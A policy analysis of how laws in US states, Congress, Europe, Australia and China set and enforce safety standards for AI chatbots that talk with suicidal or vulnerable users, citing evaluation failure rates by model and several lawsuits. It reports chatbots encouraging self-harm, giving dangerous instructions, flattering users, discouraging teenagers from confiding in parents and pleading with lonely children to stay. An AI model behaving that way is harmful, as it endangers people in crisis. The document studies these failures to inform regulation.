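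Those models are now old, and the gap may have closed or reversed on some tasks. Most of the proprietary models that Kalinich and colleagues tested in 2026 were better than clinicians at identifying suicidal statements, so a pass mark based on human performance could already be too lenient for that task.

The 7% figure also can't be applied to MIRROR-Eval, because the two tests define failure differently. Nobody has tested therapists in MIRROR-Eval's 20-turn conversations with the same judge flagging their replies, but it would be worth doing. If the judge flagged therapists in 40% of conversations, a rate of 47% for Claude Sonnet 5 would look much less alarming, and the judge would look too strict.

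The harder problem is deciding which human to compare the chatbot with. A therapist would set a high standard for a general-purpose assistant, and many users have no therapist. An untrained friend would set a much lower standard, and comparing the chatbot with nobody would let almost anything pass.

The pass mark could reasonably depend on the role the product takes on. A regulator could hold a general-purpose assistant to the level of the community support workers in the Oxford study, but a chatbot that presents itself as a therapist should have to match a therapist. By that standard, the Character.AI therapist's 92.5% is especially bad, because users have a reason to trust a product labelled as a therapist.

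A chatbot and a therapist with the same failure rate can pose different risks to the public. A therapist with a bad habit affects a few dozen patients, whereas a fault in a popular model can affect all its users on the same day. The operator can also correct the fault for all of them at once, however. Comparison with a therapist is therefore a good starting point for judging the risk to each user, but a regulator might reasonably require more of a product with 100 million users.

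### What the best current product achieves

Another rule would tie the limit to the leading product, for example by allowing at most twice its failure rate on the same test. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of conversations with five or more flags, at 10.0%, so the limit would be 20%. This is a better reason for the illustrative cap than that it is a round number. Companies would also have little basis for complaining that the limit is impossible to meet, since at least one has already met it. US water pollution law similarly bases some limits on the best technology that is available and affordable.

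The weakness of this rule is that the limit depends on which products are on the market. If the researchers had tested only companion apps, Replika would have had the lowest rate, 76.7%. Twice that is more than 100%, so every app would have passed. The limit can also become stricter quickly. If Claude's rate fell to 2%, the limit would fall to 4%, and GPT-5.5 would fail without becoming any more dangerous.

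A regulator could deal with both problems by comparing all types of chatbot, fixing the pass mark for two years at a time, and adding a ceiling that applies however poorly the products on the market perform. It would also need to find the best product separately for each kind of failure, because Claude Sonnet 5 sets the mark for the number of flags, while GPT-5.5 sets it for dangerous instructions.

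Companion companies might fairly defend humour, romance or bad language by saying that they make a different kind of product and that users want characters with personality. That argument does not extend to how a character responds when someone is planning suicide. The three Character.AI characters had very different personalities, but their rates were all between 85% and 93%, which suggests that personality was not the main problem.

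Cost is a more serious objection, because the safest model may also be expensive to run. A small operator can license a strong model or pass risky conversations to one, as OpenAI already does within ChatGPT. If it can't afford either, a minimum standard would keep it out of the market. A minimum standard is meant to exclude such operators, but doing so would give the largest AI developers an advantage over the companies that depend on them.

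### Weighing harms against benefits

A cost-benefit rule would tighten the standard until the help lost by tightening it further would outweigh the harm prevented. Unlike the other methods, it directly counts the people who lose something when a product becomes more cautious or disappears.

In the Mental Health UK survey, 20% of those who used chatbots for their mental health said a chatbot had averted a potential crisis, and 9% said one had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. The survey doesn't show how to weigh these outcomes against each other. If they count equally, the chatbots did more good than harm, but the balance reverses if triggering such thoughts is more than about 2.2 times as bad as averting a crisis is good.

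The effect of barring a product also depends on what its users do next. At MIRROR-Eval's rates, about 767 of every 1,000 conversations between people in crisis and Replika would contain five or more flags. If those users moved to GPT-5.5, the number would fall to about 167, but if they moved to something like the Character.AI therapist, it would rise to about 925. A strict rule could therefore make teenagers less safe if it drove them from mainstream assistants to obscure apps outside the law's reach.

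Any pass mark above zero allows some harm, and a pass mark of zero would rule out every product in the table. Whoever sets the mark therefore has to trade harm against benefit, even if they don't calculate it. Many people will still object to letting benefits to a large group excuse a grave injury to someone else. A family whose child has died, for example, would not accept as a justification that the chatbot had helped two other people sleep better.

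The method is most useful for deciding which failures deserve the strictest limits. A suicidal user gains nothing from dangerous instructions, so the limit on how often a chatbot gives them can be close to zero with very little loss to users. Conversations about despair can help people, but a chatbot that has them will sometimes get the tone wrong. A looser limit on those mistakes is justified, because the easiest way to avoid them all would be to refuse to talk.

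### AB 1064 and a standard of zero

In practice, legislators choose the pass mark based on what can win enough votes and the governor's signature. California tried a very strict one in 2025. According to *AB 1064* (2025), a legislative analysis that reproduces the governor's veto message, the bill would have barred companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. This included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, offering therapy without professional supervision, and putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. The analysis states that the bill's definition of a companion covered general-purpose chatbots that simulate sustained relationships, including the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used.

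Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he called the behaviour it targeted "abhorrent" but warned that such broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors. He argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely, and that barring them from it would not prepare them for a future where AI is everywhere. He also pointed to SB 243, which he had just signed, and promised to work on another bill the following year.

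Industry opponents had similarly argued that ordinary weight-loss tips might help one user and encourage disordered eating in another, and that a chatbot could not distinguish between them unless the user disclosed an eating disorder. They feared that an operator would be liable anyway, and that excluding everyone under 18 would be the only safe way to comply.

MIRROR-Eval's results suggest that Newsom's concern was justified. GPT-5.5 comes closest to meeting a standard like AB 1064's. The judge never flagged it for glorifying suicide or giving dangerous instructions, but flagged it once in 120 conversations for advancing a user towards harmful action. Because language models vary their replies, almost any of them is capable of a bad one, and a published test makes that capability foreseeable. Courts might have read "foreseeably" sensibly and ignored freak results, as supporters could argue,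 but a company would have had to risk a lawsuit to find out.

In his veto message, Newsom argued against a standard of zero failures. An outcome standard that allowed a low failure rate on a specified test would have answered his main objection, because some products could have passed, but the legislature took a different approach.

### What Adam's Law lost between drafts

In early 2026, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI to propose a ballot measure on chatbots, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They put it on hold after child safety groups and others criticised its content and the process. The successor bill, SB 1119, built on the measure's framework, and Newsom signed it into law as Adam's Law on 10 September 2026, as Eichen and Leong (2026) report in *Adam's Law*.

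The bill drew pressure from both directions. The Children's Advocacy Institute opposed an early version because it covered only severe emotional harm. The American Innovators Network, which speaks for startups, wanted the state to wait for results from SB 243 before it added another framework, according to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis. The legislature did not wait, but it removed or softened several of the strongest provisions. The drafts and final text on CalMatters, together with the committee's analysis, show these changes:

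| Subject | Earlier drafts | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Ensure that the chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor | None |
| Harmful replies to children | "Measures that prevent" them | "Reasonable measures to prevent" them |
| Warning a linked parent | Within 12 hours | As soon as practicable, or a helpline connection instead |
| After a child's death or serious self-harm | Notify a parent, local authorities and the Attorney General within 12 hours | Notify a parent as soon as practicable, if practicable |
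| Punitive damages for an injured child | Listed | Not listed |

No single draft contained all the earlier provisions. The general duty, for example, appeared partway through the process and was not in the final text.

That duty came closest to a pass mark. It set no number and allowed some failures, but an operator could have completed every assessment and still broken the law if its chatbot remained too dangerous. This was a plausible compromise between AB 1064's near-zero standard and a list of procedures. But the bill didn't explain how much risk was unreasonable, so operators would have learned the acceptable level from lawsuits.

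The addition of "reasonable" to the rule on harmful replies deserved more attention than it got. It lets an operator admit that its chatbot encouraged self-harm but argue that it took reasonable measures to prevent such replies. Without the word, a single such reply would suggest that the measures had failed. A late draft would also have treated every prohibited reply as a separate violation, but the final law dropped that provision.

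It is less clear that dropping the 12-hour deadline weakened the rule, because 12 hours is a long time when a child is in immediate danger and "as soon as practicable" could require a much faster warning. The helpline alternative weakened the rule more, as did limiting it to imminent threats. One draft had applied whenever the operator knew or should have known that a child had discussed suicide or self-harm. But the bargaining also improved the rule by adding an exception for dangerous parents, which the earlier 12-hour version lacked.

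Punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, may also still be available in some cases. Adam's Law no longer lists them, but it lets a court grant "any other relief" it considers proper and preserves claims under other laws. A family could still seek them in an ordinary injury lawsuit if the company's conduct was bad enough. Removing them from the list makes them harder to obtain for a breach of Adam's Law itself.

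The wording of a standard set by legislation reflects who could block the bill as much as what would protect a child. Still, clinicians can define a failure and researchers can count failures, but neither can replace the legislature in deciding how many to accept. That decision determines who bears the risk, and voters can remove legislators who decide badly. It would be better for the legislature to set the general level and for an expert agency to turn it into numbers, which the agency could revise as products improved.

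California also closed off most of that route. A late draft would have let the Attorney General adopt any regulations reasonably necessary to carry out the law, but the final text omits that power. Courts will therefore have to decide which measures are "reasonable", probably after a child has been hurt, and they may well compare an operator's results with its competitors'. An operator whose chatbot did as badly as Replika on MIRROR-Eval would find it hard to call its measures reasonable when another company's product had a rate of 10%.

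## How laws make the duties binding

A duty binds a company only if someone can enforce it. Adam's Law gives that power to certain public prosecutors and to children who suffer harm, while New York gives it only to the state's attorney general. Other governments rely on regulators or on general laws that predate chatbots. The method of enforcement affects how soon anyone can act and whether breaking a rule costs a company more than following it.

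### State chatbot statutes

Several states make a crisis protocol a condition of operating a companion chatbot. Under California's SB 243, an operator that doesn't maintain one must not let its chatbot engage with users, and New York's 2025 law is similar. This is a minimum standard in the strict sense, but no official checks the protocol before launch. A company can release a chatbot with a poor protocol, or none, and the condition is enforced only when someone sues.

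MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by late June, and JCOTS counted 16 with chatbot laws of some kind a month later. California and New York have since added second laws. Every law in MultiState's count requires a crisis protocol, but the means of enforcement differ:

| Statute | In force | Who can sue | What a court can order |
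|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | People injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Injured users | Damages of $1,000 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general and injured users | Remedies under the state's consumer protection law |
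| New York, 2026 law | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and surrender of profits |
| Adam's Law | 1 July 2027 for its main duties | Certain public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents | Relief for actual harm, and other orders the court considers proper |

Idaho's and Nebraska's laws also take effect on 1 July 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Tennessee has a narrower law, which since July 2026 has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals.

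Each sum in the table is small compared with the revenue of Google or OpenAI, but the total grows with the number of injured users and violations. Orrick warns companies about class actions, in which many users sue together. If 10,000 users of an app without a crisis protocol could each show an injury, SB 243's minimum would come to $10 million. The total also depends on how a court counts violations. New York's 2026 law doesn't define a violation, so the maximum penalty for 1,000 prohibited replies might be $25,000 if a court counts them together, or $25 million if it counts each one.

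A private right of action, which lets injured people sue for themselves, helps when a state has too few lawyers or too little interest in enforcing the law. But it usually applies only after someone has been hurt. A suit under Adam's Law requires that a child suffer "an actual harm as a result of a violation", according to the official summary on CalMatters. If an operator skipped its risk assessment and a teenager who used the product later harmed herself, she would have to show that the missing assessment contributed to her injury, which may be as hard as proving that the chatbot did.

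Public prosecutors avoid much of this difficulty because they can sue to enforce the duties directly. New York's attorney general can act against a company that is "about to engage" in a violation. An outcome standard would suit this kind of enforcement because the state could sue based on a test result alone.

### New York's ban on unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It prohibits particular kinds of reply, whereas California requires operators to assess and reduce risks. Its text lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that an operator may not provide to anyone under 18 (New York State Senate, 2026). They include replies that promote suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, discourage a child from seeking help, suggest that the chatbot has human emotions, offer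 its personal opinions, or flatter the user.

The law covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, unless it serves only a listed purpose such as customer service. It therefore covers ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT counts as a companion.

New York's standard comes close to the one that Governor Newsom vetoed in California. A feature is unsafe if it generates a prohibited reply "at any point" during an interaction, and the law sets no acceptable failure rate. Every product in MIRROR-Eval gave at least some replies that the evaluation's judge flagged, so a strict reading would put them all at risk of violating the law. An operator could argue that a single reply is not a "design feature". If courts reject that argument, the attorney general will in effect decide what failure rate is acceptable by choosing whom to sue.

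New York's attorney general can also write regulations, a power that the California legislature removed from Adam's Law. The attorney general could use regulations to publish a test and explain what result would lead to enforcement, which would give companies much more certainty than the statute does.

Two of the prohibitions could make chatbots worse at helping distressed children. One covers unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote. A cautious operator might therefore not let a chatbot ask what was wrong, even if it noticed a problem. The other bars the chatbot from using information about a user's health or personal life that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The student with the essay made worrying remarks on three separate days, and the chatbot could not use the earlier remarks to interpret the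 later ones.

The ban on using old information is understandable, because a chatbot that remembers a child's secrets can encourage dependence, but it has no exception for safety. It leaves the 2025 law's duty to detect suicidal ideation in place, so an operator could argue that the two laws together permit using old information to detect it. The attorney general should clarify this in regulations before companies delete useful safeguards.

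An operator may offer features prohibited for minors only after using a permitted method to determine that the user is not a minor, so adults who refuse the check get the restricted version. While state regulations on age assurance are not in effect, the operator must offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't rely on a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. The operator must delete the information it collects for the check immediately afterwards, with a narrow exception for other legal duties.

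The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That overstates the case, since a chatbot can explain algebra without flattering the student. But the law also prohibits replies that imply a professional relationship or a role as an authority figure, which could apply to a chatbot that introduces itself as a student's tutor. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves the line between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour unclear. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called it the strongest law of its kind in the country.

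New York's law voids any contract term that waives liability under the law, or shifts it to someone else in exchange for use of the product. OpenAI cited its terms of service in the Raine case, but a company could not use such terms to escape a New York enforcement action.

### Bans and parental controls in Congress

Congress has considered several instruments for children but enacted none of them:

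| Bill | Main rule on chatbots | Furthest stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bars minors from companion chatbots | Senate Judiciary Committee, 22–0, 30 April |
| CHATBOT Act | Requires parental consent and gives parents controls | Senate Commerce Committee, voice vote, 5 August |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Bans advertising to minors through chatbots and limits memory | Senate Commerce Committee, voice vote, 5 August |
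| KIDS Act | Requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI | House of Representatives, 267–117, 29 June |

The GUARD Act's restrictions depend mainly on a user's age. It would bar minors from using AI companions and prohibit all chatbots from holding sexual conversations with minors or encouraging them to commit suicide, according to the Miami Herald. As introduced, it set fines of up to $100,000. Operators enforcing the access ban would not need to judge whether a particular child is in crisis, but a suicidal 16-year-old who has been using a companion would lose it as soon as she failed an age check.

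Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act would let children keep using chatbots if a parent consents. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that the bill would put minors' accounts on the strongest safety settings by default and let parents limit time and turn off notifications. Operators would have to refer suicidal children to crisis resources and, if the account is linked to a family account, notify a parent. Cruz describes notifying the parent as a duty, whereas Adam's Law lets the operator connect the child to a helpline instead. Legis1, a legislation-tracking service, adds that parents could read their children's conversations. That would probably deter children from confiding in the chatbot even more than occasional alerts do.

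Cruz also voted for the GUARD Act. The two approaches could coexist if Congress barred minors from companions and gave parents control over general-purpose assistants. The law would then have to distinguish clearly between the two kinds of product, which the GUARD Act's current definition doesn't do.

The Youth AI Privacy Act kept its duties but lost much of its force in committee. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee removed the private right of action, so families could not sue under the bill. EPIC, a privacy group that had endorsed the bill, still supported its aims. In debate, Senator Ted Cruz wanted parents to be able to allow longer memory, for example for language learning, while Senator Maria Cantwell warned that unlimited memory posed risks to children.

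Industry also opposes the milder bills. CCIA's *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* (2026) objects that the bills replace parents' discretion with prescriptive federal mandates and vague standards. The complaint fits the CHATBOT Act poorly, because most of its provisions give parents choices they might not otherwise have.

Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

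Democrats have been on both sides of the main dispute about children's online safety, so the change of party does not settle it. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act contains a duty of care, which the House left out of its package. According to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026), Frank Pallone, a Democrat, negotiated the House version, while Cantwell, also a Democrat, urged the House to reject it. A new law would also normally need President Trump's signature.

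### Consumer protection suits and the FTC

States can sue chatbot companies under general consumer protection laws, even without a statute specific to chatbots. These laws prohibit unfair and deceptive business practices, which can include falsely claiming that a product is safe.

The eight suits filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 use these laws. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal matters with parents, friends or authorities. OpenAI replied that it has already built protections for children. It said nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers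 average less than 15 minutes a day on it. Those figures describe typical use, so they are little help in judging the risk to the small group of teenagers in crisis.

Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and British Columbia sued in September, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida's earlier suit names Sam Altman as well as OpenAI. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Calvert (2026) expects Florida's suit to become a model for other plaintiffs and to show legislators which problems might need a statute, whether or not Florida wins.

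Such suits can change a product through settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger child safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The measures bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI similarly asked for policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". Its request is reasonable because a settlement with OpenAI would leave a teenager free to move to a less careful app. But companies that want a common rule should accept a statute, since a lawsuit cannot provide one.

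At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots and limit harm to children. It issued the orders under its power to collect information for studies, which it can use without suspecting a violation. The inquiry can inform later enforcement, but it doesn't require any company to change a product. Even when the FTC sues under its general ban, it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation.

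### Medical-device law

In the United States, whether a chatbot used to treat depression needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends largely on what its maker says it is for. The FDA regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. An app sold as a treatment for major depression is likely to need FDA review, while a general-purpose assistant used the same way generally does not. When an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any.

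When the law applies, the FDA can require clinical evidence before sale and reports of injuries afterwards. But a test based on intended use gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims. A careful developer that wants to prove its product treats depression faces a costly review, while a companion app marketed as "someone who listens" may face none. California's "capable of" test avoids this problem.

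### Online-safety and AI law in Europe and Australia

Parliament wrote the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly for search engines and services where users see content from other users. Ofcom, the regulator, says the act covers a chatbot if it searches several websites or lets users share characters or conversations with one another. A private conversation with a chatbot that does neither can fall outside the act. Ofcom can fine covered services up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

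In February 2026 the UK government announced plans to apply the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Encouraging suicide is a crime in England and Wales, so the change would address the most dangerous replies. It would do much less about a chatbot that misses five signs of distress and produces a holiday itinerary, because the itinerary isn't illegal content.

The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban covers systems that materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Regulators need not prove that the company intended this effect. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

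The ban's list of vulnerabilities is narrower than it looks. It clearly covers a 14-year-old, and a person with a diagnosed psychotic illness could qualify through disability. A 78-year-old widower might qualify through age, but a recently bereaved woman of 40 probably would not unless her bereavement counted as a social situation. Regulators must also show that the system exploits the vulnerability. A companion chatbot that pleads with a lonely child to stay fits that test better than an assistant that misses a hint of distress. The ban is useful against manipulation, but it doesn't specify how an operator should respond to a suicidal user.

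Under European data protection law, Italy's privacy authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data in 2023, partly because of risks to children, and fined its maker €5 million in 2025. The authority could act because Replika handled personal data without a proper legal basis or adequate age checks, and it did not have to show that any conversation had harmed someone.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner registers industry codes and can enforce them. Since March 2026, these codes have required companion chatbots to prevent children from accessing sexual content and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and to use age assurance where the risk is high. Breaches can lead to penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In October 2025, before these requirements took effect, the commissioner issued legal notices requiring four companion chatbot companies, including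 the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they protect children.

These codes are more binding than a voluntary promise but are not statutes. Industry drafts them, so they can be technically practical, but the commissioner can refuse to register a weak code and write a standard herself. The Australian commissioner can cite a duty written for chatbots, while an American attorney general usually has to persuade a court that a broadly worded law covers them.

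### Human takeover in China's draft rules

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, proposed more direct control over AI that imitates human personality and engages users emotionally. Its draft measures would require a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raises suicide or self-harm, and would require the operator to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Children and older people would supply these contacts when they register, so the draft would cover the widower of 78, whom American child-safety laws do not cover.

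The draft also proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a safety assessment for services with at least one million registered or 100,000 monthly users. Regulators could order an operator to correct a failure and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Because regulators could act without a family's lawsuit or a long trial, enforcement would be faster than under any of the American statutes, but users and companies would have fewer ways to challenge a bad decision.

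In a human takeover, a trained person can ask what the user means and stay until help arrives. But if each takeover lasted half an hour, the 1.5 million at-risk users in the earlier illustration would need about 19,000 full-time staff. False alarms from the illustration's least accurate detector would raise that number to about 143,000. A company might meet the duty with hurried or untrained workers, and the user would then lose a familiar chatbot without gaining much.

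Contacting a guardian has the same drawbacks as in California, and the draft's rule is harder to avoid because the rule treats contact as the normal response. Americans who favour human review should study how takeover works in practice before copying it, including how long users wait and how many stay in the conversation.

### Lawsuits over defective products

Families can sue under ordinary injury law even where no chatbot statute exists. In a product liability claim, they argue that the design was defective or that the company failed to warn users of a danger. In a negligence claim, they argue that the company did not take reasonable care. A court can award compensation and sometimes punitive damages, and the lawsuit can force the company to disclose internal documents that no regulator has seen.

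The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, when Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

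The ruling is influential, but it decided only whether the case could continue, and it does not bind other courts. Legis1 notes that Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle families' cases. Because of the settlement, no appeal court will review Conway's reasoning in that case.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows another limit of private lawsuits. When an American company files for bankruptcy, most private lawsuits against it stop automatically, and families may have to compete with lenders and suppliers for whatever money remains. Governments can usually continue cases that enforce safety laws, though collecting a penalty is harder. A small companion app could cause serious harm and have almost no money to compensate the people it hurt. A legislature that relies on private lawsuits should therefore consider requiring operators to carry insurance.

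New statutes can strengthen these claims. In many states, breaking a safety law is evidence of negligence, and sometimes it is enough to presume negligence. If a chatbot lacked the protocol that SB 243 requires, a family's lawyer could use that to show that the operator failed to take reasonable care, though the family would still have to prove that the failure caused the harm.

Companies may also raise Section 230, a 1996 federal law, as a defense. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider", which is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's defamatory post. Character.AI relied mainly on the First Amendment when it tried to have Garcia's case dismissed, so the ruling did not settle whether Section 230 protects chatbots.

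The case against immunity for chatbot companies seems stronger than the case for it. The statute denies immunity to anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, and a chatbot composes sentences that nobody else has written. The argument for immunity is that a model learns from other people's writing and responds to the user's own request, somewhat as a search engine shows extracts from websites. The question is harder for companion apps when a user invented the character, because the user then supplied part of the material. Even so, the company's model wrote the reply, and a claim about missing age checks or alerts doesn't depend on who wrote the reply.

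### Whether Congress will override the states

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

The president alone cannot limit how strictly states regulate AI. Donald Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate it, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months later that states were increasingly doing so. His order can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws, but a court would still need a legal ground to strike them down. The order exempts child safety, but a crisis duty that covers all users, such as SB 243's, does not clearly qualify, so adults' protections are less secure.

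Congress has discussed several versions of preemption in 2026. In June, the White House proposed that Congress block state AI laws and in return pass the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a law against unauthorised digital replicas (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*; GovTech, 2026, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a federal duty of care with an override of state AI laws.

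These drafts' effect on chatbot laws would depend on small differences in wording. A ban on state laws about AI "development" might not affect crisis referral requirements, because these concern how an operator runs a finished product. Adam's Law is more vulnerable because its risk assessment covers a chatbot's design, and an operator could argue that a duty to assess and change a design regulates development.

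The House's KIDS Act does not preempt state AI laws, and its supporters describe it as a floor. Yet a coalition of 44 state attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections for children, according to PYMNTS. Their concern is reasonable because a company sued by a state will use any ambiguity in the Act to defend itself.

The main argument for preemption is the cost of compliance. ITIF warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. A small operator might need a lawyer to compare a dozen definitions of a companion, and conflicting rules could force it to build different products for neighbouring states. Chatbots are also used across state lines, so one large state can in effect set rules for people who never voted for its legislators.

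Opponents can reply that Congress has not replaced the state laws. A three-year suspension without a federal minimum would remove duties companies already have toward suicidal users. State laws also let researchers compare the effects of California's assessments and New York's prohibitions, which may differ.

State laws are also less chaotic than critics suggest. As of June, MultiState found three main schedules for reminding users that they are talking to AI: every three hours for everyone, every three hours for minors only, and every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. An operator that adopted the last schedule everywhere would satisfy all three. This approach works when one rule is stricter than another, but not if one state requires a chatbot to check a child's earlier sessions for signs of distress and New York's law forbids it to use them.

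A federal floor on crisis response would be the best compromise. It would protect users in states that have no law, and Congress could override only state rules that make it impossible to comply with another safety duty. A federal ceiling would be defensible only if it were at least as protective as the state laws it replaced, and none of the chatbot bills that advanced in 2026 clearly meets that test.

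### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits how far American governments can restrict or compel speech. It matters for chatbots even if a machine has no right to speak, because companies have speech rights and users have a right to receive information. A state defending its law will usually describe it as a product safety rule, while the company will describe it as censorship.

Requirements to give crisis referrals are comparatively easy to defend. The Supreme Court lets states require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the burden is reasonable. A helpline number is factual and few people object to it, but a company could argue that it isn't information about the company's own service.

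Recent cases on social media show how a state can go too far. On 13 November 2026 NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued New York over mandatory mental health warnings on social media platforms. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) presents the warnings as an attempt to make companies speak for the state. A court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. A warning that a platform may damage mental health makes a disputed claim about the platform, whereas a referral to 988 does not. Legislatures can reduce the risk by requiring only the contact details and letting operators write the rest of the message.

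Restrictions on what a chatbot may write are more vulnerable to free-speech challenges. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and held that children have speech rights. New York's ban on chatbots expressing personal opinions or flattering users depends on the content of the reply, and courts normally demand a very strong justification for such rules. The state will argue that it is regulating a manipulative design and that no person is expressing an opinion when a chatbot claims to have one. That argument is plausible when a companion chatbot tells a lonely child it loves her, but weak when an assistant says it prefers one novel to another.

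Even a ban on encouraging suicide can be struck down. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court ruled in the case of a man who had encouraged or advised suicide in online chats. It struck down the state's ban on doing so but upheld the ban on assisting suicide. New York's law covers replies that promote suicide as well as those that facilitate it. Courts may still uphold it, because it applies to children, whom states have more power to protect, and to a commercial product.

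A broad duty of care faces a similar objection. David Inserra of the Cato Institute told Liu that the Kids Online Safety Act would let the government define protected content as dangerous to minors. A company facing a vague duty might remove even helpful discussion of suicide. Process standards carry less of this risk because a duty to run tests and keep a protocol doesn't dictate what the chatbot writes.

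Age-check requirements are more likely to survive a court challenge than they were a few years ago. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites with large amounts of sexual material. It reasoned that states may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental. That decision would be harder to use in defense of the GUARD Act, because most conversations with an AI companion are not obscene, even by the standard for minors.

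NetChoice is also challenging New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a law on social media feeds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The new chatbot law refers to the age-check methods permitted under that act. If a court blocked those rules, the chatbot law would still work, because it requires operators to use another reasonable method when the rules are not in effect. But a ruling that age checks burden adults' speech too heavily would also threaten this fallback, and without it operators would have no lawful way to decide which New Yorkers may use the full product.

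## Voluntary commitments or binding rules

Companies chose to build many of the safeguards that distressed users encounter today. No federal law in the United States specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, and the main duties in Adam's Law do not begin until July 2027. Statutes add legal costs for little gain if companies would build the same safeguards anyway, but their record since 2024 suggests that companies can act quickly and seldom do so unprompted.

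### What companies promised, and what came first

| Date | Company | Step for users in distress | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources | Megan Garcia's lawsuit |
| August 2025 | Meta | Changes to how its chatbots respond to teenagers | A Reuters report on its internal chatbot rules |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Plans for parental controls and saved emergency contacts | The Raine family's lawsuit |
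| September 2025 | OpenAI | A promise to contact parents or authorities about suicidal teenagers | An FTC inquiry |
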